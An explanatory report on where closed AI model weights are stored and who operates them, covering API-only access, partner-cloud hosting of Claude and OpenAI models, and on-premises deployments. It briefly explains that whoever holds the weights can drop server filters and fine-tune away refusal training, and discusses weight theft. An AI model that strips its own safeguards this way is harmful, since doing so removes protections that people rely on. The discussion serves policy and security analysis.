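# Closed AI models hosted on partner clouds and in customers' data centres

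## What closed weights are and what API-only access restricts

The developer of a closed AI model does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models are the best-known examples. Users send inputs to a running model and receive outputs, often through an application programming interface (API), but never get the weights. This restriction is usually called API-only access.

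Copies of the strongest closed models run on other companies' clouds, and since 2025 some have also run in customers' own buildings. "API-only" therefore does not mean that only the developer has the model, and it did not mean that in 2023 either. How much the restriction still achieves depends on who holds the copies and what they can do with them.

### Weights, inference and APIs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). When a user sends a prompt, software turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, much of it multiplication by the weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

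During training, the developer has the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those models are now old and the costs have changed, but training is still far more expensive than inference, and whoever obtains the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it.

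An API is a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. Requests to a closed model go to a server, which can check the account that sent them, screen the prompt, run the model, screen the answer and record both before returning any text. These controls are separate from the weights, so they work only while every request has to pass through that server.

OpenAI adopted this design in 2020, when it sold access to GPT-3 through an API. It had published the full weights of GPT-2, an earlier and much less capable model, after a staged release during which it looked for misuse and found little. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it chose an API for GPT-3 because the revenue helped fund research and because it could respond to misuse by changing who had access, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

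The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, sets out seven levels of model release. People commonly call the first four "closed": models that no outsider can use, models behind a single application such as a chatbot, models behind an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A customer who fine-tunes through an API changes how the model behaves but doesn't receive the altered weights, which stay on the server. At the other three levels, the public can download the weights. Many people call all these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them because their developers don't release the training data or training code.

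### What a holder can do that a user cannot

The weights are a file, and whoever can read a file can copy it as often as they like. It is not even an especially large file. Its size is roughly the number of parameters (for present purposes, another word for weights) multiplied by the space that each one takes up:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte each = 1 trillion bytes = 1 terabyte

That fits on one ordinary portable drive. A 10-gigabit network link could move it in under a quarter of an hour.

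Published models can be used to check the sum. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), the download page for a family of models from a Chinese developer, gives their size as one trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905*, which describes one model in the family, the files use an 8-bit format. That is about one byte per parameter, or about one terabyte in total. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the download is only 1.56 terabytes. It is smaller per parameter because it is compressed with a format that iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* names as MXFP4, which stores each number in roughly four bits, or half a byte. Kimi K3 is near the top of the known range for published models, which Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, put at under one billion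 to nearly three trillion parameters.

Outsiders cannot do this arithmetic for most closed models, because the developers do not publish the sizes. RAND described frontier weights as reaching terabytes, but its figure for GPT-4 rested on an outsider's estimate. Developers are also becoming less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Still, a closed model several times the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a handful of drives. RAND thought the size of the file gave some protection, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and stop than a model's architecture (the plan of its layers), which an engineer can memorise. That helps against a thief on a monitored network, but much less if the organisation monitoring the network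 is also the one copying the weights.

Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model. When a chatbot declines to help with a weapon, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter on the server. A holder can leave out the filter and fine-tune the model on examples that undo the training. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has also weakened models' safety training by accident. Some developers of open models now try to build in resistance, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, but it is uncertain how well this holds up against a determined attacker. This evidence comes from published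 models, but an attacker who obtained a closed model's weights could use the same method, which needs only the weights and a way to train them.

API-only access also lets the developer monitor how its models are used. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and cut off several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument seems sound. Still, operators see fairly little through an API. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is the joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, accept that API providers can monitor usage but describe the providers' view of what customers do with a model as narrow.

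A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. A hosting site can take down a published model, which will stop casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

All of this assumes that the holder can run a frontier model. Besides the weights, RAND listed computing power for inference and the architecture, which a capable holder might work out from the structure of the weights. Computing power is harder for a private person to get. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine needs quick access to all of them. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, suggested an Nvidia server with 1,440 gigabytes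 of graphics memory, and the download is slightly larger than that. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is little reassurance for closed models on partner clouds, because the organisations that receive the weights are cloud companies and large institutions, which own such servers or can easily rent them.

### Where the file is

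"API-only" describes how users get access to a model. It doesn't specify where the weights are stored or how many organisations have a copy. In a statement for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI (2023) said it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", and that everyone else got access through an API. Two companies could therefore have the weights of an API-only model.

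The number of copies of a closed model can grow without any change that a user would notice. For Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot access, according to the AWS documentation page *Data protection*. A program that calls the model on Bedrock sends a request and gets text back, just as it would from the developer's own server.

So the label is too coarse to show who controls a model. Five more specific questions do better:

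1. Who stores the weights? This means every organisation with the file on its machines, whoever owns the copyright.
2. Who could read them? Usually the host can, but storing and reading can come apart, for instance through confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use.
3. Who runs the model and sees its traffic? The prompts and answers are where misuse is most likely to show.
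4. Who sets the safeguards? These include the filters around the model, the rules for accounts and any retraining that alters what the model refuses.
5. Who can change or withdraw the model? Somebody may need to repair a flaw, cut off a customer or delete the copy altogether.

When a model runs only on machines its developer controls, the developer stores the weights, sees the traffic, sets the safeguards and can replace or switch off the model for every user at once. Not all of the developer's staff need to be able to read the weights because, as RAND observed, most work with a model does not require free access to them, and a company can put interfaces in between that make copying difficult. Far fewer people may therefore be able to steal the model than use it every day. In this arrangement, API-only access restricts everything it appears to restrict. If a state-backed group abuses the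 model, the developer has the records to find the group and the means to shut it out, and the group has no copy of the weights to keep using. This arrangement is a useful reference point, but it does not describe the whole industry. OpenAI did not fit it in 2023, and Anthropic, whose models Amazon also hosts, does not fit it today.

### A published model

By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge to anyone who obtains the model's files, including the weights. Anyone with enough disk space can store the weights and read them, so there is no fixed list of who stores them or who can read them.

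Anyone with the hardware can run K3. On the day of its release, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts. Most of the providers charged the same price as Moonshot. Each host, including Moonshot, sees only the prompts that reach its own servers, and a company that runs K3 privately need not show its prompts to anyone.

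A customer of one of these providers also uses an API and may never handle the weights. Open and closed models can both be used through an API, but API-only access is a restriction that applies only if the weights are unavailable by any other route.

Each operator decides which safeguards to use. Moonshot can train refusals into the version it publishes, but it cannot make anyone keep them or require a host to put a filter in front of the model. It keeps some legal control through the licence, which applies an extra condition to any business that sells access to models and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, has exceeded $20 million over twelve months. Such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. A large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply. But the condition doesn't technically prevent anyone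 from running the model, and it is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to break the law with it.

The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw on its own servers, and the fix reaches every user there. Moonshot can publish a better version of K3, but each operator decides whether to install it, and some never will. Deleting the official download would leave every existing copy working.

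Four arrangements lie between these two ends. In resale, a cloud company bills for a model that still runs on the developer's infrastructure. In partner-cloud hosting, the cloud company stores the weights and runs the model on its own machines, as AWS does on Bedrock and Microsoft does on Azure. A vendor-operated on-premises copy runs in the customer's building on machines that the developer or a cloud company administers. Amazon announced Claude models of this kind for customers' data centres in December 2026 (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). With a customer-operated copy, the developer delivers closed weights under licence and the customer runs the model.

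## Closed models on partner clouds

Cloud companies sell access to AI models through catalogues. Amazon's catalogue, Bedrock, offers more than 100 models, according to AWS. Customers sign up, send requests and pay in much the same way for each model. The listings look alike even when the deals behind them are quite different.

In resale, the developer still runs the model, while in hosting, the cloud company runs it. A licence like the one Microsoft has from OpenAI also lets the cloud company build the model into its own products and sell them under its own name. Two companies can have more than one of these deals at once. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and also uses them in its assistant, Copilot.

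Resale can be hard to distinguish from a developer's own service, because developers also rent machines from cloud companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*, OpenAI turned to Google's cloud in 2025 to run ChatGPT and its API in several countries, alongside Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle. Google hosted the service on its machines, but the service was OpenAI's own. A model that "the developer runs" may therefore still be in a cloud company's building. Customers need to find out both whose machines a model runs on and who operates it, since the invoice shows neither.

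### Claude on Bedrock

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. In every region where Bedrock is available, AWS keeps one "model deployment account" for each developer whose models it offers. Each account is a sealed-off part of the cloud with its own storage, computing power and permissions. The Bedrock team owns and operates all these accounts.

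When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes what AWS calls a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in that developer's account. The developer cannot enter the account, so it cannot read Bedrock's logs or the customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic confirms this for its own models in Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, a guide to one of the service's two entry points: its staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there. (Whether AWS's staff can read the weights is a separate matter.)

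Many customers want a model's developer to be locked out of it. A bank that already trusts AWS with its records can then use Claude without also trusting Anthropic with them. The mention of training software is surprising. AWS probably needs it because it lets customers customise some of the models it offers. This means a host can receive the tools for altering a model along with the model itself.

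Suppose that an insurance company in Dublin has a program that summarises claims with Claude. A request from that program takes the following path:

1. The program sends the text of a claim to a Bedrock address that contains the name of an AWS region, in this case Ireland. The request has the same format as a request to Anthropic's own API, so a programmer can move from one to the other with few changes.
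2. The program signs the request with temporary AWS credentials. AWS checks the signature and checks that whoever is behind it has permission to run this particular model. The insurer needs an AWS account for this, but not an Anthropic one. AWS also sets the criteria for access to each Claude model. Most are open to every Bedrock customer or to those who meet AWS's conditions, while the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to a limited group, require verification.
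3. AWS decides where to run the model. If the insurer has chosen global routing, the request can go to any region with spare capacity. It can also restrict the request to the European Union, or to Ireland alone, for 10 per cent more. Anthropic lists 27 regions from which customers can call Claude through this entry point, but only seven of them support direct routing within a single region. The region that receives a request is therefore not necessarily one that holds the weights.
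4. The copy of Claude in the deployment account runs on the prompt, and Bedrock streams the answer back to the program.
5. AWS records the request in its logging services, where the insurer can look it up, and adds the cost to the insurer's AWS bill.

Neither the claim nor the summary reaches Anthropic, and AWS is responsible for any abuse screening on this path. Anthropic cannot read what customers send through Bedrock, but it has some control over how much they send. The default limit is 2 million input tokens a minute. A customer can ask for up to 5 million, and anything beyond that needs Anthropic's approval.

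The insurer gets fewer features than it would from Anthropic directly. Through this entry point, Claude cannot run code on Anthropic's servers, fetch web pages or use Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for multi-step tasks. All of these depend on other systems that Anthropic runs around the model, which do not come with the copy. A host can build substitutes. For example, AWS now provides a web search tool for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, which uses an index of the web on AWS's own servers.

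### Claude Platform on AWS

In May 2026, AWS customers got another way to use Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* described a service that Anthropic itself operates and customers reach through their AWS accounts. Verdict's *AWS introduces Claude Platform to global customers* reported that AWS was the first cloud company to offer the service.

If the Dublin insurer switches to this service, its program still signs each request with AWS credentials, and an AWS gateway still checks them. The gateway then creates a signed token that confirms the customer's identity and forwards it to Anthropic, whose systems run the model and return the answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles only the billing and identity data. Anthropic is the "data processor" for the prompts and answers, which in data-protection law means that it handles them on the customer's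 behalf. On Bedrock, AWS is the data processor.

The contracts differ too. Except for login and billing, the insurer becomes Anthropic's customer. When it signs up, it creates an organisation in Anthropic's systems and accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. Anthropic sets its rate limits. New models usually arrive on the same day as on Anthropic's own API, whereas on Bedrock they follow AWS's schedule.

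The location of the machines has changed since the launch. In May, Anthropic said the service processed data outside the AWS boundary, so this was simple resale. By November, Anthropic was using AWS machines to process requests, run the model and store customers' content, although some of this may still happen elsewhere for workspaces (the units into which customers divide their projects) from before 18 September 2026. The weights that serve a new customer are therefore on Amazon's machines whether the customer chooses Bedrock or the Claude Platform, but the two services differ in who administers those machines.

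Customers can also use both services, which draw on separate pools of computing capacity. Anthropic points out that a customer can switch to the other if one fails. A program could send one request to a copy of Claude that Anthropic runs and the next to a copy that Anthropic cannot access, and its users would probably not notice. Anthropic recommends Bedrock for customers who need AWS to be the only company that processes their data.

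### Claude on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google long sold Claude through Vertex AI, which has since become part of its Agent Platform. Anthropic's *Claude on Vertex AI* listed Vertex AI as a partner-operated platform in June 2026. The service is now called Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed). According to Anthropic's document of the same name, Google sets the quotas, governs data handling and decides when to retire each model. Google's retirement dates can differ from Anthropic's. In November 2026, the Google-managed service still listed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, though as deprecated, while the Claude Platform on AWS listed neither.

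On 23 October 2026, Google added a version of Claude that Anthropic manages. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) presents it as an addition to the Google-managed service, not a replacement. Google Cloud describes it as access to Anthropic's own platform with Google's login and billing. The computation stays on Google's machines (Anthropic, *Claude on Google Cloud*). Like AWS, Google Cloud now offers one version that it runs itself and another that Anthropic runs on the cloud company's machines.

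Microsoft added Claude later, announcing it in Foundry, its model catalogue, on 18 November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). During the preview, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, an option still available as "hosted on Anthropic" (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*). When the preview ended in 2026, customers could also run Claude on Azure's machines in the United States (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that under this new option Azure's infrastructure handles the whole request, from its arrival to the computation on the graphics chips, though Anthropic remains the seller.

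The new option's label, "hosted on Azure", means that Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, not that Microsoft operates the service. Anthropic operates it under both options, according to its developer documentation, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS runs Claude.

Some customers care a great deal about this distinction. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic remained the data processor even on Azure, that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and that content flagged by automatic safeguards could leave Azure for Anthropic to review. It quoted an anonymous consultant on Reddit who said that a big Dutch bank had forbidden the use of Claude through Foundry for this reason. This is only one comment, but the objection is natural for a bank that has approved Microsoft but not Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic now says instead that flagged content stays on Azure's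 machines, where Anthropic reviews it, and that only data without prompts or answers, such as safety scores and billing records, goes to its own systems.

Only seven of the 18 Claude models that Microsoft's Foundry lists can run on Azure, and none is a Fable or Mythos model. Google Cloud calls Fable 5.2 Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. AWS and Google both serve Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from copies that they run themselves. The table gives the position in November 2026.

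| Offering | Whose machines | Who operates the model | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS, with possible exceptions for older workspaces | Anthropic | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google | Anthropic | Yes |
| Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Microsoft | Anthropic | No |
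| Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic's own or rented | Anthropic | Yes |

In 2025 Anthropic earned 47 per cent of its revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to the filing for its stock-market listing, which CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* cites from Reuters. Most of that revenue presumably came from models that Amazon and Google ran, because the Claude Platform on AWS did not exist yet and Google's Anthropic-managed version became generally available only in October 2026. Some may have come from subscriptions to Anthropic's chat product that companies bought through a cloud marketplace.

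### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models go back to GPT-3. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) agreed to license the model to Microsoft "for their own products and services". Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, which seems to have meant that no other company would get the same kind of licence. OpenAI went on selling access to GPT-3 through its API, and existing users noticed no difference.

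OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer in Azure, and its API ran on Azure as well, so the weights had been on Microsoft's machines from the beginning. The licence gave Microsoft permission to put the model into its own software instead of just renting computers to OpenAI.

By January 2025 the arrangement covered much more than one model. Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products like Copilot, and that OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure and ran there. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's use of Google's cloud for part of its API later the same year, unless the exclusivity applied to who could sell the API rather than to every machine that ran it.

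Microsoft could lose some of these rights if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Only the board could make that declaration. After such a declaration, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to every later one. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

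The two companies replaced these terms in October 2025. In its summary, OpenAI (2025) divided its intellectual property into research and everything else, with different time limits:

- Research means the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models. It also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. Microsoft's rights to research would last until 2030, or until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, if that came first.
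- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, and they would cover models from after the arrival of AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI listed what does not count as research and stays with Microsoft: model architecture, model weights, the code for inference and fine-tuning, and technology for data centres.

Microsoft's rights to GPT models go beyond API access. They cover the architecture, the weights and the fine-tuning code, and Microsoft owns the computing power, so it has what it would need to alter a model's behaviour. Its research rights extend to models that OpenAI never releases. These rights do not prove that OpenAI has handed over a copy of every model, but OpenAI said in 2023 that Microsoft had the weights of its most powerful models.

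Microsoft may also use OpenAI's work to build its own AI. The October terms let it pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within limits on computing power, but OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems that train today's leading models. A licence holder like Microsoft therefore has far more freedom than a host like AWS. Nothing in AWS's account of Bedrock suggests that AWS may use Claude as the starting point for a competing model.

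The terms changed again on 27 April 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* (Noles, 2026) called the new relationship less exclusive. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud, though new ones still go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.

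Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models as before, but it can no longer keep other companies from getting the weights, so more companies could hold copies. The licence now has an end date, and the public summary of the April terms mentions no AGI test for it.

### OpenAI's models on Amazon's and Google's clouds

Amazon had been preparing for this change for months. In February 2026, it and OpenAI announced a partnership that included an investment of up to $50 billion and a joint product for AI agents on AWS. That day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a statement that OpenAI's new deals did not alter the October terms. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* cites reports from The Information that Microsoft executives thought the AWS product might breach Microsoft's exclusive rights, and from the Financial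 Times that the company had considered legal action.

The April amendment settled the dispute, and OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview of its models, its coding tool Codex, and an agent service it had developed with AWS. OpenAI said the launch included GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. But according to The Decoder, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said customers could start with GPT-5.4 and would get GPT-5.5 within weeks.

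Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) said Microsoft had given up exclusive rights to "resell" OpenAI's products. "Resell" is fair in everyday business language, but it obscures where the models run. Bedrock hosts OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that customers could power Codex with models "served directly from Amazon Bedrock" and that Bedrock would process all the customer data. AWS applies the system of deployment accounts to every developer on Bedrock. If it makes no exception for OpenAI, copies of OpenAI's models are in accounts that OpenAI cannot enter, just as copies of Claude are.

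AWS quickly expanded its range after the preview. By November 2026, it listed the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as generally available, and then GPT-6 Astra, which it called OpenAI's newest and most capable model. About half a year earlier, AWS had offered none of OpenAI's closed models.

AWS also offers two cybersecurity models from OpenAI's Daybreak programme, but only to eligible customers. OpenAI trained one of them, Daybreak Red, specifically to find weaknesses in software and reproduce attacks that exploit them. Restricting which customers can use such a model makes sense, but AWS needs a working copy of it to serve even one customer that OpenAI and AWS approve.

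Google followed on 21 October 2026, announcing that OpenAI's models would come to its cloud. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reported a private preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for selected business customers. Customers buy access through Google's marketplace and pay on their Google invoice. We can't tell from the billing who runs the models, since customers also pay for the Claude Platform on AWS through a cloud marketplace, and Anthropic runs the models on that platform.

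The way the service handles data is better evidence of who runs it. According to Help Net Security, Google Cloud processes the requests of programmers who connect Codex to it, and Google promises that prompts and answers will stay within set boundaries. StartupCafe's Romanian report *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026) adds that the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure. It is therefore fairly safe to call Google the host. Google is probably also the operator, because it makes promises about the data in its own name, which it could hardly do if OpenAI ran everything. This is less certain, however, because the "dedicated" machines could be ones that Google sets aside for OpenAI to administer. Google also plans to add confidential computing.

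Google develops Gemini, so under this deal it stores the best model of a direct competitor. OpenAI had been using Google's machines for ChatGPT and its API since 2025, and those machines needed the weights to answer prompts. OpenAI's weights were therefore probably already in Google's data centres, under OpenAI's administration, for about a year before an OpenAI model appeared in Google's catalogue.

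## Closed models in customers' buildings, run by a cloud company

Some organisations cannot send their data to a cloud company's buildings. According to Infobae, an executive at the Turkish bank Akbank said that banks in Turkey have to keep their systems and data inside the country. Cloud companies now offer to bring their own machines to such customers and run closed models on them there.

The customer supplies the space, electricity and cooling. The cloud company supplies and installs the chips, storage and network equipment, loads the model's weights and maintains the system. Although the equipment is in the customer's own building ("on-premises"), the customer's staff never receive the weights.

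Customers may want this for reasons other than secrecy and regulation. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) also mentions organisations that have data-centre space and power but need someone to supply AI equipment, which is scarce. Developers benefit too. Infobae relays an argument from TechCrunch that more and more companies are adopting open-weight models because they can run them on their own equipment. Anthropic, whose model is closed, had no way to offer it in those data centres.

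Google offers its Gemini models this way, and AWS offers Claude and OpenAI's models. Google developed Gemini, so when it runs the machines, no other technology company gets the weights. Anthropic has already given Claude's weights to AWS, which then puts another copy in a building that neither company owns.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is Google's product line for running its cloud services outside its own data centres. It comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version, which has no outside network connection. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, more than a year before any Claude model was available on-premises.

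For the connected form, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes "dedicated Google-managed hardware" attached to the customer's local network. The customer's programs use that network to send requests, which can include images, audio, video and PDF files. A command lists the available Gemini models, so a customer can choose among the versions Google has provided but cannot add others. Google also uses Confidential VMs (isolated virtual machines) and attestation to protect the weights and prompts while the model runs.

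An air-gapped site is harder to run remotely because Google's engineers have no network connection to log in through. Someone from Google, a contractor or the customer has to administer it on site. If the customer's staff do all of this work, the arrangement is close to a customer-operated copy, and Google depends much more on the hardware to keep the weights from them.

Google can send a new version of Gemini to a connected site over the network, but at an air-gapped site somebody has to bring it in and install it. Air-gapped sites will probably tend to fall behind, and an old version with a known flaw can stay in use until whoever runs the site replaces it. The same is true of a published model, although far fewer people run Gemini this way and Google knows who they are.

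In 2026 Google added sites through Dell, which makes servers, and Cirrascale, which rents out computers for AI. Dell's servers can be installed in a customer's own building, while Cirrascale's data centres belong to neither Google nor the customer. Both deals increase the number of places where Gemini's weights could be, but they don't show how many customers have taken up the offers.

### AWS AI Factories

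AWS launched AI Factories on 2 December 2025. In its launch notice, AWS (2025) offered to equip a customer's data centre with AWS Trainium chips or Nvidia processors, along with storage, networking and cloud services such as Bedrock. Customers would get leading AI models through Bedrock without having to negotiate a contract with each developer.

Each AI Factory serves one customer or a "trusted community" that the customer chooses. Amazon gives the example of government agencies that share a site as part of a national AI programme. The machines could then be in one agency's building, and the other agencies would use the model over a network rather than in their own buildings.

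AI Factories are large installations. HeadTopics' *AWS、データセンター内AI基盤構築サービス「AWS AI Factories」の新機能としてOpenAIおよびAnthropicのAIモデル提供を発表*, a summary of a Japanese news report, describes them as a large-scale service built around AI, separate from Outposts, an earlier AWS service that puts part of its cloud in a customer's data centre. AWS says on its product page that customers can scale up to thousands of graphics chips and use them to train models as well as run them. A single copy of a model needs much less hardware. Kimi K3, for example, would fit on two of the Nvidia servers that Notebookcheck suggested for it. The additional machines let many people use a model at once or let the customer train its own.

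#### The models on offer

On 2 December 2026, exactly a year after the launch, Amazon announced that AI Factories could run Claude. It said this was the first time Claude models had been available on-premises.

Customers can get Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Fable, the more capable line, is probably available only in some regions. DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's own announcement, says that access to Fable varies by region, and Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) says that only a limited number of regions have it. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) and Infobae are less specific and list Fable with the other models. New Claude models will reach AI Factories as they become available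 in AWS's ordinary regions.

AWS announced OpenAI's models for AI Factories at the same event. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes them as "becoming available" and says the choice of individual models will depend on geography. In its post about the event, OpenAI (2026) emphasised other parts of the expanded partnership, namely cybersecurity models on Bedrock, credits for eligible customers and joint engineering support. So there is less detail about which OpenAI models a customer can have on site than there is for Claude.

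#### What stays in the building

Suppose the Dublin insurer from the previous section has its own data centre and orders an AI Factory for it. The program that summarises claims needs few changes because it uses the same Bedrock interface as before. The insurer can also set up Anthropic's applications, such as Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for office work, to send their requests to the machines on site.

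When the program sends a claim, Claude processes it in the insurer's building. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026) describes a diagram Anthropic published of the system. According to this description, the automatic safety checks also run on site, and the prompt, the answer and any data the system keeps stay there.

Each AI Factory is attached to a "parent" region in AWS's public cloud. Administrators manage the site through that region with the usual AWS tools, and software updates arrive through it. AWS distinguishes this management from the "data plane", the part of the system that handles the customer's content. Business Quarter reports that the data plane stays inside the AI Factory unless the customer decides to connect it to services in the region. If the insurer chooses to link Claude to an archive of old claims in an AWS region, some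 of its data will be outside the building.

A customer with strict rules would also have to be careful with Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which AWS and Anthropic announced the same day and which is now in preview. It is a version of Anthropic's Managed Agents that AWS operates. Amazon says that the agents' data stays within AWS and that Anthropic has no access to it. That may satisfy a bank, but it is a weaker promise than keeping the data within the bank's own data centre. AWS now runs Anthropic's agent harness, the software that directs a model through a task, as well as the model.

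AWS employees also remain involved. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the customer and AWS agree on the nationality and security clearance that the operating staff must have, which suggests that the machines still need people to run them.

#### How long it takes

Anybody with a credit card can start using an API within minutes, but AWS estimates that an AI Factory normally takes three to six months to set up, depending on the configuration and the supply of components. That period starts only when the customer hands over a data centre with enough power and cooling for AI equipment. A customer that was ready on the day of the Claude announcement could therefore expect a working site between early March and early June 2027.

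This makes it unlikely that many copies of Claude were running in customers' buildings in December 2026, though some may have been. AI Factories had been on sale for a year, and AWS could have added Claude to a site it had already built.

### Who is using it

Amazon named three organisations in its announcement: Akbank, the Brazilian legal-software company Forlex, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. It said they were "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Some news reports made stronger claims about Akbank.

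Wheatley calls Akbank an early adopter that "is using" Claude on-premises to run customer support and improve its risk management. Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026) lists Akbank among the users of Claude models, but a bank can use Claude through the cloud without a copy on site. DonanımHaber says Akbank will use the new system, then calls the bank a potential user. Clubic says only that the bank is looking closely at the system.

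Amazon's version is the most credible. A cloud company launching a product has strong reason to announce any customer already using it, but Amazon chose a weaker phrase. Statements by Gökhan Gökçay, the Akbank executive, also support this version. According to DonanımHaber, he said that Claude in the bank's own data centres *could* help it answer customers faster and manage risk better. Wheatley describes the same two uses as already under way, so he probably reported a possibility as fact. Unless Akbank or AWS says otherwise, the bank is best counted as an interested customer.

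Petrobras is further from a decision. Its head of cloud architecture, Fabiano Sanches, said the company "is exploring" AI Factories and weighing technical feasibility and cost alongside its digital sovereignty requirements. According to Clubic, Petrobras is interested in the equipment for heavy scientific computing as well as AI.

Forlex is an unusual case because the duty of confidentiality falls on its customers. Daniel Bichuetti, its co-chief executive, said that many Brazilian law firms need to keep their clients' data in their own data centres. An AI Factory at Forlex would keep that data out of the public cloud, but the data would still be in Forlex's building. Few law firms have room for a cluster of AI chips, so a shared site may be the best they can get. Whether that meets their obligations depends on the rules about third parties holding client data.

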